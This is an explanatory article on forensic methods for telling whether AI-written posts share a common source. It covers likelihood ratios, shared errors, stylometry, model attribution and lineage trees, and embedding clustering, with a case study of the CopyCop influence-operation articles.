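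Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to testing whether different sources become indistinguishable. They wrote ten texts that made the same points about artificial sweeteners with varying degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and ran 100 rewriting chains from each. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts' average scores spanned 4.81 points at the start and 0.60 at the end, when they were all close to 4.4.

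A faint trace of the original order remained. Chains that began with the five more confident texts ended 0.25 points higher on average than the rest. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, guessing from one final text whether its source was one of those five would be right about 59% of the time. Averaging the scores of many final texts from the same source would be more accurate, but only if the texts came through separate chains, because a hundred posts reworded from one late version would all inherit that version's changes.

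## How can a shared source be told from coincidence?

Suppose two posts about the closure of Marsh Lane pool both compare the price of a new boiler with the cost of the Christmas lights. The posts may be rewordings of one message, or both writers may have heard a councillor make the comparison at a public meeting. They may also have used the same model, one that tends to compare repair bills with Christmas spending. Or people may be sharing a tip to ask a chatbot for "a complaint that mentions something the council wasted money on", and in a small town the Christmas lights are an obvious candidate.

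These explanations predict different patterns. Two people at the same meeting should agree about what happened but mention different parts of it. If the model is responsible, the comparison should also appear when other people ask it about a closing pool. A popular prompt should produce posts with the same structure but different content. An investigator can check for patterns that come from the model or the prompt by asking a model to write posts on the subject without giving it the suspected source.

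### How alike are independent answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from rival companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases.

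These similarity scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. A score of 0.75 between two posts about a swimming pool may therefore mean only that both are about the pool. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

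Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. People, too, have called time a river since antiquity. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people by running 23 models on 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
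|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between a single model and different people hardly changed. They report no such check for different models, so the smaller gap between different models and different people is less certain.

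Embeddings may also exaggerate how much different models agree. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using the score

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

Here D_random is the average distance between randomly paired answers, D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, and D_intra is the distance between one model's answers to that prompt. N is 1 if switching models makes no difference, and 0 if different models' answers to the same prompt are as far apart as random pairs. N was 0.905 for embeddings and 0.805 for a measure that matches texts sentence by sentence, but only 0.341 for a measure of shared runs of words.

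Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between texts from different models fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Meanwhile, individual models became more repetitive on most measures. Accidental matches in specific content are therefore a growing problem mainly among texts from the same model.

To judge a match, an investigator needs to know how often a model comes up with the matching detail unprompted. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to take the second left in 50 of 100 continuations, and a bakery is mentioned in 16. Neither detail is in the opening, and no continuation resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up. Someone who found a few of these continuations online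 could easily mistake the bakery for a detail from a lost source text.

Changing models might not help much. Xu and colleagues found plot elements from Llama 3's stories in GPT-4's continuations nearly as often as in Llama 3's own continuations.

### Weighing a match

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict the evidence:

LR = P(evidence | the text comes from the source) / P(evidence | it does not).

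Suppose that a source has ten optional details, that a rewrite keeps each with probability 0.6, and that background texts on the same subject contain each with probability 0.1. Every detail present multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Every missing detail multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. For a text with six of the ten details,

LR = (0.6/0.1)⁶ × (0.4/0.9)⁴ ≈ 1,820.

The evidence favours derivation from the source by about 1,820 to 1. If models tend to write similar things about this subject, so that background texts contain each detail with probability 0.4, the ratio falls to (0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 2.3.

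This makes the choice of background texts crucial. Posts that people wrote before chatbots existed could give a rate of 0.1 when the right figure for AI-written posts is 0.4. The background should match the suspicious posts in subject, length and, as far as possible, how they were produced.

Even 1,820 to 1 doesn't mean that the text probably comes from the source. That also depends on how common derived texts are, which is known as the base rate:

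odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR.

If one text in 10,000 comes from the source, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1,820 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15%. In a million posts, about 100 would come from the source, and 25 of those would have exactly six details. Only about 138 of the other 999,900 would have six, but they would still outnumber the 25 from the source.

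| Details present | LR, background rate 0.1 | Probability of derivation | LR, background rate 0.4 | Probability of derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 135 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1,820 | 15% | 2.3 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 24,576 | 71% | 5.1 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 331,776 | 97% | 11 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60 million | 99.98% | 58 | 0.6% |

With the higher background rate, even a text with all ten details probably isn't derived from the source. Other evidence can raise the probability by narrowing the search. For example, if one in ten posts from a group of accounts is derived from the source, a post from that group with six of the ten details has a 99.5% probability of being derived, assuming a background rate of 0.1.

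People may disagree about the base rate or have no good way to estimate it. *Evidence and Evolution* (2010), a review of the philosopher Elliott Sober's book on evolutionary evidence, quotes him as warning that an obscure starting probability makes the final one obscure too. It therefore makes sense to report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply their own base rate.

The figure of 0.6 also needs measuring, ideally by having the suspected model reword test messages. It will be lower if an operator tunes the generator for variety or a text has gone through many rewrites. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, about 34% of the details survived 100 rewrites. At that rate, with a background rate of 0.1, finding four of the ten details in a text would favour derivation by only 21 to 1.

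### When the details are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the details are independent once we know whether a text comes from the source, so that finding one detail doesn't make another more or less likely.

The pool example breaks this rule, because the details about Joan Pike tend to disappear together. Suppose the six details in the worked case form two blocks of three, and each block always appears or disappears as a whole. They then count as two pieces of evidence instead of six, and the ratio falls from 1,820 to 6² × (4/9)⁴, or about 1.4.

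Independence can also fail because the background is a mixture. For example, 1% of the background texts might draw on a council press release that has all ten details, and each of these texts might keep each detail with probability 0.6. If the remaining 99% have each detail with probability 0.095, the average is still 0.1. But the ratio for a text with six details drops to about 96, because nearly all background texts with six details come from the press release. So an investigator has to count how often background texts contain several details together, as well as how common each detail is.

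Models tend to select the same content as important, which makes such combinations more likely. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared their choices with passages that people had highlighted for their own use. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each model or person chose 14. Two people had about 4 choices in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9.

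Much of this overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After correcting for that, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found 0.6 extra shared sentences for the readers and 2.8 for the two models. Those two models agreed unusually closely, but a typical pair of models still agreed about 2.3 times as much as two readers. If two strangers ask different models to summarise the council's report on the pool, the summaries will therefore probably share many details, even if neither stranger has seen the campaign's message.

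### What a formal test needs

Biologists have had a similar argument about whether all life descends from one ancestor. A tree of life can't settle it, because a program can build a tree even from random sequences (Theobald, 2011, *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*). In 2010 Theobald, a biochemist, published a formal test that compared how well a single family tree and several separate ones explained proteins found in all the main branches of life. He calculated that a single ancestor was at least 10²⁸⁶⁰ times more probable, according to Science News' *All present-day life arose from a single ancestor*.

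Theobald chose this approach because the usual one doesn't compare a common origin with separate origins. Biologists often calculate a P-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity between random sequences. A tiny P-value is good evidence that the sequences aren't random, but proteins with separate origins could still have become alike because they do the same job. Likewise, two posts about a swimming pool will be more alike than two random posts, whether or not they share a source. A proper test needs the probability of the evidence under both a common origin and separate origins, and the separate-origins explanation has to allow for this kind of convergence.

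Koonin and Wolf argued in *The common ancestry of life* that Theobald's test failed on this point. When they simulated proteins that had converged on similar sequences without a common ancestor, the test still favored common ancestry with virtual certainty. They accepted that life has one ancestor but doubted that this test had shown it.

Theobald replied that the similarities among real proteins are nested, with groups inside larger groups, as a branching history would produce, while those among the simulated proteins are not. A star-shaped tree could explain the real proteins' similarity but not the nesting, and it fitted them even worse than separate ancestry did. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion about life, but it doesn't make the test reliable for data without nesting.

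Many sets of AI texts have no nesting. If a model rewords one message a hundred times in separate requests, the texts form a star, and each includes each detail with some fixed probability. If the model instead writes a hundred posts on the same subject with no source, each post also includes each detail with some fixed probability. The two sets differ only in how high the probabilities are, so the suspicious posts alone can't show which process produced them, however many there are. Only background texts can show which details the model would have included anyway.

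Critics also objected to how Theobald prepared the data. Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012), in *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, argued that aligning the sequences beforehand biased the result by making them look more related. They showed that the method favoured common ancestry even for two gene families that seem unrelated. *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry* reported that the test remained biased even when researchers included only sequences that looked similar.

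Investigators of AI texts usually start with posts they noticed because of their similarity, so they face the same bias. Drawing up the list of details after reading those posts makes the bias worse. As a precaution, investigators can make the list from half the posts and test it on the other half. If a keyword search found the suspicious posts, the same search should be used to select the background texts. Investigators can also run the whole procedure on sets of AI texts known to have no common source and count the false alarms.

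These checks are necessary even when the ratio is huge. Suppose twenty independent posts each have six of the ten details, and we assume a background rate of 0.4. If either all the posts come from the source or none do, their combined ratio is 2.25²⁰, or about 11 million. But if the true background rate is 0.6, the same as for rewrites, the combined ratio is 1.

### Why errors are the best evidence

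When the source text is lost, the investigator can only compare the variants with one another. Suppose that two posts are both rewrites of something, and that a share r of all the texts they might be based on contains a certain detail. If both posts come from the same text, the probability that both have the detail is r × 0.6 × 0.6. If they come from different texts, it is (0.6 × r)². Dividing the first by the second gives

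LR = 1/r.

The ratio depends only on how rare the detail is, because how often rewriters keep it cancels out. If half of all reports about the pool mention the boiler, finding it in both posts gives a ratio of 2. If one report in 10,000 wrongly gives 1962 as the year England won the World Cup, finding that mistake in both gives a ratio of 10,000.

This calculation assumes that rewriters never add the detail themselves. This assumption often fails for models because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. If they chose at random, two models that both got a question wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. They agreed substantially more often than that, especially if they had the same developer or architecture, and two closely related versions of Llama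 agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, since a writer has far more ways to be wrong than a list of options allows. But these results suggest which errors are weak evidence of a shared source. A popular misconception, such as a famous saying credited to the wrong person, could easily appear in two unrelated AI texts. The false World Cup date is better evidence because most models would give the right year.

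### The CopyCop articles

Operators make errors too, such as publishing a model's remarks about its instructions. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) looked for traces like these in 2,646 French articles from 84 websites posing as news outlets. They used 2,385 articles from the ordinary French press for comparison. VIGINUM and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had linked the 84 sites to CopyCop, a network that spreads stories for a pro-Russian influence operation.

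Icard and colleagues had a language model search for leaked instructions, and it flagged 238 articles on 50 of the sites. In 115 of these, the model that wrote the article had commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article didn't mention President Macron. Another 81 contained a persona, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience, and 42 had stray English. The counts are approximate because the researchers didn't check the detector against human judgements.

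One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a ten-point checklist where the model had recorded how it followed each instruction. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French with different wording and to remove references to other media. The model also had to condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and to write positively about Vladimir Putin.

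| Finding | Common origin it supports |
|---|---|
| Ten-point checklist in one article | An earlier source text and a detailed prompt, for that article |
| Comments about the task in 115 articles | Similar prompts |
| Expert personas, mostly on one site | A prompt specific to that site |
| Stray English in 42 articles | None; it suggests only that a model wrote them |
| Heavy sentence overlap in nearly 10% of articles | A shared source text, or copying from one article to another |
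| Results of a rewriting test | Related models |

The checklist is excellent evidence that someone had a model reword an existing article. It doesn't show that the other articles were reworded from the same source, and many clearly weren't, since they cover different subjects. Icard and colleagues argue that the operator applied one fixed set of instructions throughout. The comments about Macron support this to some extent, as does the scarcity of quotations. In a typical CopyCop article, 11% of sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the press. But human propagandists may also quote few sources, and the personas suggest that at least one site had its own prompt.

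Sentence overlap is the most direct evidence that the CopyCop articles share source texts. After removing duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection. In the ordinary press, where outlets may also reuse copy, the figure was 2.5%. The other 90% or so of the CopyCop articles did not overlap this heavily, but they could still include thorough paraphrases of a common source.

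To identify the model, Icard and colleagues assumed that a model asked to improve a text changes AI writing less than human writing. They had seven models rewrite both collections. The three Llama 3 models that Insikt Group suspected changed the CopyCop articles less, as predicted. However, the difference was largest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected, and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, showed it too. The two collections also differ in style and purpose, which could affect how much a model changes them. The result is modest evidence for a family of models. It is not evidence of a shared message, since anyone can download these models.

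None of the findings in the table independently identifies the operator. Icard and colleagues chose the websites because earlier investigations had linked them to one campaign.

### An error that models repeat by themselves

A strange phrase can have a single origin and still be poor evidence that two recent texts are related. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, the phrase probably arose when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. It has since appeared in scientific papers and AI responses. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology call such errors "digital fossils". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that Claude 3.5 produced the phrase, possibly because it was in the model's training data.

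An editor of manuscripts would treat this phrase as an ideal shared error. Texts that contain it probably have a common ancestor, but that ancestor may be the misread page from 1959. Two people who asked a model about microscopy last week could both have gotten the phrase without seeing the same message.

An investigator can test whether a shared error could be a coincidence by having several models write about the subject without the suspected source and counting how often the error appears. If it never appears in 1,000 independent texts, its background rate with those models and prompts is probably below 0.3%. If a rewrite has a 0.6 chance of keeping the error, the error would then be at least 200 times as likely to appear in a post derived from the source as in an independent one.

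## What does writing style reveal about where a text came from?

To learn how often a model produces a shared error by itself, an investigator should ideally test the model that wrote the suspicious posts. The posts are anonymous, but their style may indicate which model wrote them. Scholars have used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, mainly to determine who wrote disputed works.

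### Measuring style

The classic evidence is how often a writer uses function words, such as "the", "of" and "but". These occur in texts on any subject, and few writers choose them deliberately. Burrows's Delta, which the Australian literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, compares texts on their most common words, most of which are function words. For each word i in a text T, it computes

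zᵢ(T) = [fᵢ(T) − μᵢ] / σᵢ,

where fᵢ(T) is the word's rate in the text, μᵢ is its average rate in a comparison collection, and σᵢ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate usually varies. The distance between a disputed text D and an author's known writing A is then

Δ(D, A) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(A)|,

where n is the number of words compared. Burrows used up to 150. Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates, Ames and Boyd (rates are per 100 words):

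| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| and | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.6 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

The z-scores are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0 for the disputed text, 1.0, −0.5 and 1.5 for Ames, and 0.4, −0.8 and −1.0 for Boyd. So Delta is 0.5 for Ames and 1.1 for Boyd. Boyd's raw rates are closer in total, but the disputed text uses "but" unusually often, as Ames does, and Delta gives that more weight. (Delta always has a nearest candidate, even if somebody else wrote the text.)

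The method needs long texts, because word rates in short ones don't reflect the writer's habits. In a 50-word post, a single "but" gives a rate of 2 per 100 words and a z-score of 15, while no "but" gives a z-score of −5.

Character sequences give a program more to count. The three-letter sequences in "ferry" are "fer", "err" and "rry", and a 50-word post has roughly 300 three-character sequences, including spaces and punctuation. Their counts reflect word endings and punctuation habits, but also the topic, since any post that mentions a ferry contains "fer".

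The third approach is a learned style representation. Researchers train a neural network on texts by known authors until it gives texts by the same author similar lists of numbers, like an embedding for style instead of meaning. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) checked that one of these networks, LUAR, relies on more than vocabulary. Shuffling the words of each text reduced LUAR's accuracy at naming the author from 71% to 20.5%, while an ordinary embedding model's accuracy only fell from 38.5% to 36%. A newer method, in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), needs no training on known authors. It uses a language model's word probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another.

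### The writer and the source

Suppose three models each rewrite three messages:

```
             model X    model Y    model Z
message 1      1X         1Y         1Z
message 2      2X         2Y         2Z
message 3      3X         3Y         3Z
```

A stemma should group texts by source, while stylometry should group them by writer. This difference rarely matters for manuscripts, because a scribe who copies word for word also copies the author's style, but a model that rewords everything replaces that style with its own.

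In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly repeated paraphrasing makes a text's original author harder to identify. They collected texts on the same subjects by people and by six language models, including ChatGPT, and trained classifiers to tell the seven "authors" apart, counting people as one. Then they had ChatGPT and three other programs paraphrase the texts three times in a row. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the best classifier's average F₁ score for identifying the original author fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one paraphrase, then only slightly, to 0.31 after the second and 0.29 after the third.

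Most of the errors were attributions to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT counts as the author of its own paraphrases, the first drop is 7% instead of 57%, partly because the task is easier when the right answer is the same for every paraphrase. The crudest classifier, which used tf-idf word counts, did worst on the original texts but slightly better than the others on ChatGPT's paraphrases, presumably because the paraphrases kept words tied to the subject.

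Researchers had made different, often unstated, assumptions about who the author of a paraphrase is. Those who used paraphrasing to fool AI detectors assumed it was still the original author, while those who paraphrased human texts to build collections of AI writing assumed it was now the model. Tripto and colleagues concluded that the answer depends on the purpose, because the original author matters for plagiarism and the model matters for detecting AI writing. Tracing doesn't require a choice between them, because a reworded post has both a source text and a model that reworded it.

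*Spotting AI's Touch* (2024) found the same pattern in single passages. Paraphrased passages had a perplexity of around 12, whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

### How much of the human author survives

An operator may write the first draft of every message and have a model polish it. Malik and Awan tested whether the drafter's style is still detectable afterwards. They trained LUAR and a simpler program, which counts characters and words, on posts that 50 bloggers wrote before the age of chatbots. They had a small language model rewrite 200 other posts by the same bloggers "for clarity and professionalism". Texts in the study averaged 190 words.

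| Program | Original posts | Rewritten posts |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 81.5% correct | 15% correct |
| Character and word counts | 81% correct | 42.5% correct |

Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so some trace of the blogger remains. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini lowered LUAR's accuracy nearly as much as rewriting with the small model. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice didn't help much, and neither did pooling posts. With 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify the writer every time, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%.

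The simpler program probably held up better because it also detects topics, which rewriting doesn't change. This effect is clearer in news articles, where LUAR identified the right journalist 71% of the time before rewriting and 70% after, because each journalist covered a fixed subject. A program presented as a style detector could therefore group posts about Marsh Lane pool because of their shared topic.

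Style is a poor way to find a rewrite's source, even when all the candidates are available. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, then matched each rewrite to the original with the most similar style, measured mainly by character sequences. The closest original was the wrong one more than 85% of the time, even for the model whose rewrites were easiest to match. The rewrites were also more like one another than the originals were.

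### Identifying the model

Under good conditions, programs can identify which model family wrote a text very accurately. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) made five versions of a language model, each adapted to the output of one family: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. Their program attributes a text to the family whose version predicts it best, word by word, and limits how much any one word can count. On texts of about 90 to 220 words, it was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 84% when the texts came from newer models than the ones in training, and 74% when the type of text was also new.

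Those texts were written from prompts such as a news headline. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, paraphrased theirs. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, one per family, and tried to identify the model that had written the original answer:

| Version of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81% |
| Fully paraphrased | 72% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation and its first and last words | 56% |
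| The same, last 50 words only | about 27% |
| The same, first 50 words only | about 22% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

Models that answer a question freely differ in what they say and how they arrange it, as well as in wording, and a paraphrase preserves much of the content and arrangement. This may explain why the 72% seems to contradict Tripto and colleagues, who found that one paraphrase hid most authors. After full paraphrasing, measures of layout, length and repetition alone still identified the source of 48% of the answers.

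Rewriting a text leaves a model far fewer choices than writing a new one. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on kinds of task absent from its training data. It identified the model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewrites. So in the grid above, one model's rewrites of ten sources do resemble one another, and ten models' rewrites of one source do differ, but often too little for a program to identify the model.

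Short posts are harder to attribute. Accuracy on 50-word pieces was 22 to 27%, which is too low to say anything about a single post, though these pieces came from longer answers and may differ somewhat from complete posts. Pooling an account's posts should help if one model wrote them all, but not if the classifier keeps mistaking that model for the same related model. When choosing between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the classifier was right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

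These tests also assume that the true model is among the candidates. Anyone can download a model and train it further, so no list of candidates is complete.

### Family trees of models

Developers make new models by training existing ones further, which is called fine-tuning, and they often don't say which model they started from. Researchers have borrowed methods from biology to work out this descent. The resulting family trees show which model came from which, but not whether one text was derived from another.

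In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) treat prompts as genes and the models' short completions as variants of those genes. They give each model 128 unfinished lines of text, 32 times each, and record how often each word or piece of a word comes next. The distance between two models is −log S, where S is the cosine similarity of their completion rates, and the researchers use neighbour joining to build a tree from these distances. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented history exactly. When the prompts were lines of code, the branches were again right but the root was in the wrong place.

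*Stemma* is closer to the common-error method, because it looks for inherited wrong answers. It works like this:

1. Give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Ask each question four times, moving the options round so that every option appears once under each letter.
2. Keep the questions that the model consistently gets wrong in the same way and by a clear margin. Drop those where an unrelated model tends to choose the same wrong answer.
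3. Rank the remaining questions by how clear the margin is and how rare the answer, and keep the best 40.
4. Put these to the suspected descendant, again in four orders. The score is the number of answers that match the original model's, divided by 160.

The test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The AUC, which is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.967. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would count as related, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs. The choice of questions made most of the difference:

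| The 40 questions | AUC | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.751 | 14% |
| Chosen at random from the original model's wrong answers | 0.844 | 44% |
| Also consistent, clear and unusual | 0.948 | 67% |
| Best-ranked of these | 0.967 | 88% |

This is good support for the common-error method from an unexpected direction.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of whole answers. They put 600 prompts to each of 305 models, compute an embedding of every answer, and compress the results into one short list of numbers per model. Their method recognised related models with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM. However, the dataset had only 83 related and 83 random pairs, and only a fifth of them were used for testing.

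All three methods compare behaviour, so they can mistake imitation for descent. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) instead compares the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a set of 117 models, this distinguished parent-child pairs from pairs of independently trained models from different companies with an AUC of 0.9994, compared with 0.912 for PhyloLM. Neighbour joining recovered 35 of 49 known families from the weights and 20 from the completions. Ritch also found that PhyloLM placed unrelated models from the same company closer together than unrelated models from different companies, another example of convergence. But comparing weights can't show that a developer trained one model to imitate another's answers, and weights are available only for downloadable models.

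Like manuscript trees, these trees need outside evidence to show which model descends from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data as that evidence. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and its descendants inherit the improvement. Given the training examples and the original model, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance in trees of seven models.

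None of this works on a batch of anonymous posts, because an investigator can't ask the model behind them 160 multiple-choice questions or read its weights. An automated account that answers whatever people ask it might be an exception.

### What the model's identity adds

Establishing that two posts came from the same model adds very little evidence of a common source if the model has millions of users. As with a shared detail, the likelihood ratio depends on rarity. The ratio favouring one campaign that uses a single model over two strangers is 1/p, where p is the model's share of AI posts on the subject. If the model writes half of those posts, the ratio is only 2.

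Matching two posts to a rare model adds much more evidence only if the classifier makes very few mistakes. If the model writes one post in 1,000 and the attribution is always right, the ratio is 1,000. But if the classifier recognises 90% of that model's posts and wrongly assigns it 1% of everyone else's, most posts given the rare label are mislabelled, and two posts with that label give a ratio of only about 8.

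The ratio grows quickly with more posts. Twenty posts from the model with a half share would give 2¹⁹, or more than 500,000 to 1, if strangers chose their models independently. But they may not, because most users of a platform with a built-in writing assistant might rely on that assistant.

Even a sound ratio of that size would favour one operator over many strangers, but it wouldn't show whether the posts had a common source text. An operator could produce twenty complaints about the pool in the same model's style either by asking the model for twenty or by having it reword a single complaint twenty times. A mixture of styles also doesn't rule out a shared source, since an operator can have several models reword one message. The rewriting test on the CopyCop articles had the same limit, as it pointed at most to a family of models.

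Knowing which model wrote the suspicious posts is more useful for setting up the tests of shared details, because the same model should produce both the background texts and the reworded test messages. If the attribution were wrong, the rates measured from them would be wrong too, so it is safer to repeat the test with every plausible model and rely on the weakest result.

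## How well does clustering by meaning group texts from one source?

Coding details and building trees are practical for a few hundred posts at most. Someone monitoring an election may have millions, and first needs a quick way to find the ones that might share a source. The usual way is to compute an embedding of every post and group posts with similar embeddings.

### From sentences to clusters

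A language model can compare two sentences by reading them side by side, but it has to do this for every pair, and a collection of 10,000 sentences has about 50 million pairs. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimate that finding the most similar pair this way takes about 65 hours with the language model BERT. Their model reads each sentence once to compute its embedding, a list of numbers, and then compares the embeddings with simple arithmetic, which cuts the time to about five seconds. For example, the cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers or more.

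The simplest way to form groups is to link any two posts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Dash and colleagues used 0.9 to find copied messages. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026), a comparison of influence operations before and after generative AI, used 0.82 to include paraphrases too.

A similarity threshold is only meaningful for a particular embedding model. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The average similarity was 0.11 with one model, 0.52 with another and 0.92 with a third, which was not trained to compare sentences. With the third model, a threshold of 0.9 would link unrelated comments. Text length also affects similarity. When Liu and Shu kept the first 150 words of each comment instead of the first 10, the second model's average rose from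 0.45 to 0.61.

Rewordings of one claim sometimes score only slightly higher for similarity than different claims do. In *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026), three wordings of one claim about extreme heat scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while different claims scored 0.91 to 0.93. Results also vary by embedding model. In one simulation of AI-written news in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), articles became slightly less alike according to one model and slightly more alike according to two others. An investigator therefore has to set the similarity threshold separately for each model, using background texts of about the same length as the suspicious posts.

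A single threshold also treats every group alike, although some sources may produce tight groups and others loose ones. Density-based clustering looks for regions with many posts, whatever the spacing between them. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) explains the steps of HDBSCAN, a popular program of this kind. Imagine seven posts at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 on a line:

1. For each post, find the distance to its second-nearest neighbour (users can choose a different number). This core distance is 1 or 2 for most of the posts, but 19 for the post at 30.
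2. For each pair of posts, take the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and their two core distances. This pushes isolated posts further away.
3. Connect all the posts in a minimum spanning tree. Its links have lengths 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 and 19.
4. Remove the links from longest to shortest, and keep the groups that hold together over the widest range.

To measure how well a group holds together, HDBSCAN uses

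stability = Σ (λᵢ − λ_birth),

where λ is 1 divided by the link length, λ_birth is its value when the group first appears, and λᵢ is its value when post i drops out. The two groups of three appear when the program cuts the link of length 8 and last until it cuts those of length 2. Each scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125, or 2.25 together. Keeping everything in one group would score only about 0.80, so the program reports two groups and labels the post at 30 as noise.

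Users also set a minimum group size. A campaign with fewer posts than the minimum is classed as noise, but *Top2Vec* (2020) warns that a high minimum can merge unrelated groups. *Top2Vec* uses HDBSCAN to find the topics in a collection of documents, and treats each dense region as a topic. A dense region that HDBSCAN finds in a day's posts may therefore be only a shared topic, not a campaign.

### Same topic or same source?

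*Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) measured how finely embeddings distinguish subjects. Yoo used citations to sort 1.6 million scientific papers into sub-fields and then into much narrower research questions. Across four embedding models, 45 to 52% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours were in the same sub-field, but only 15 to 21% were on the same narrow question. That is still far above the rate for random pairs, which would match on the narrow question less than 0.05% of the time.

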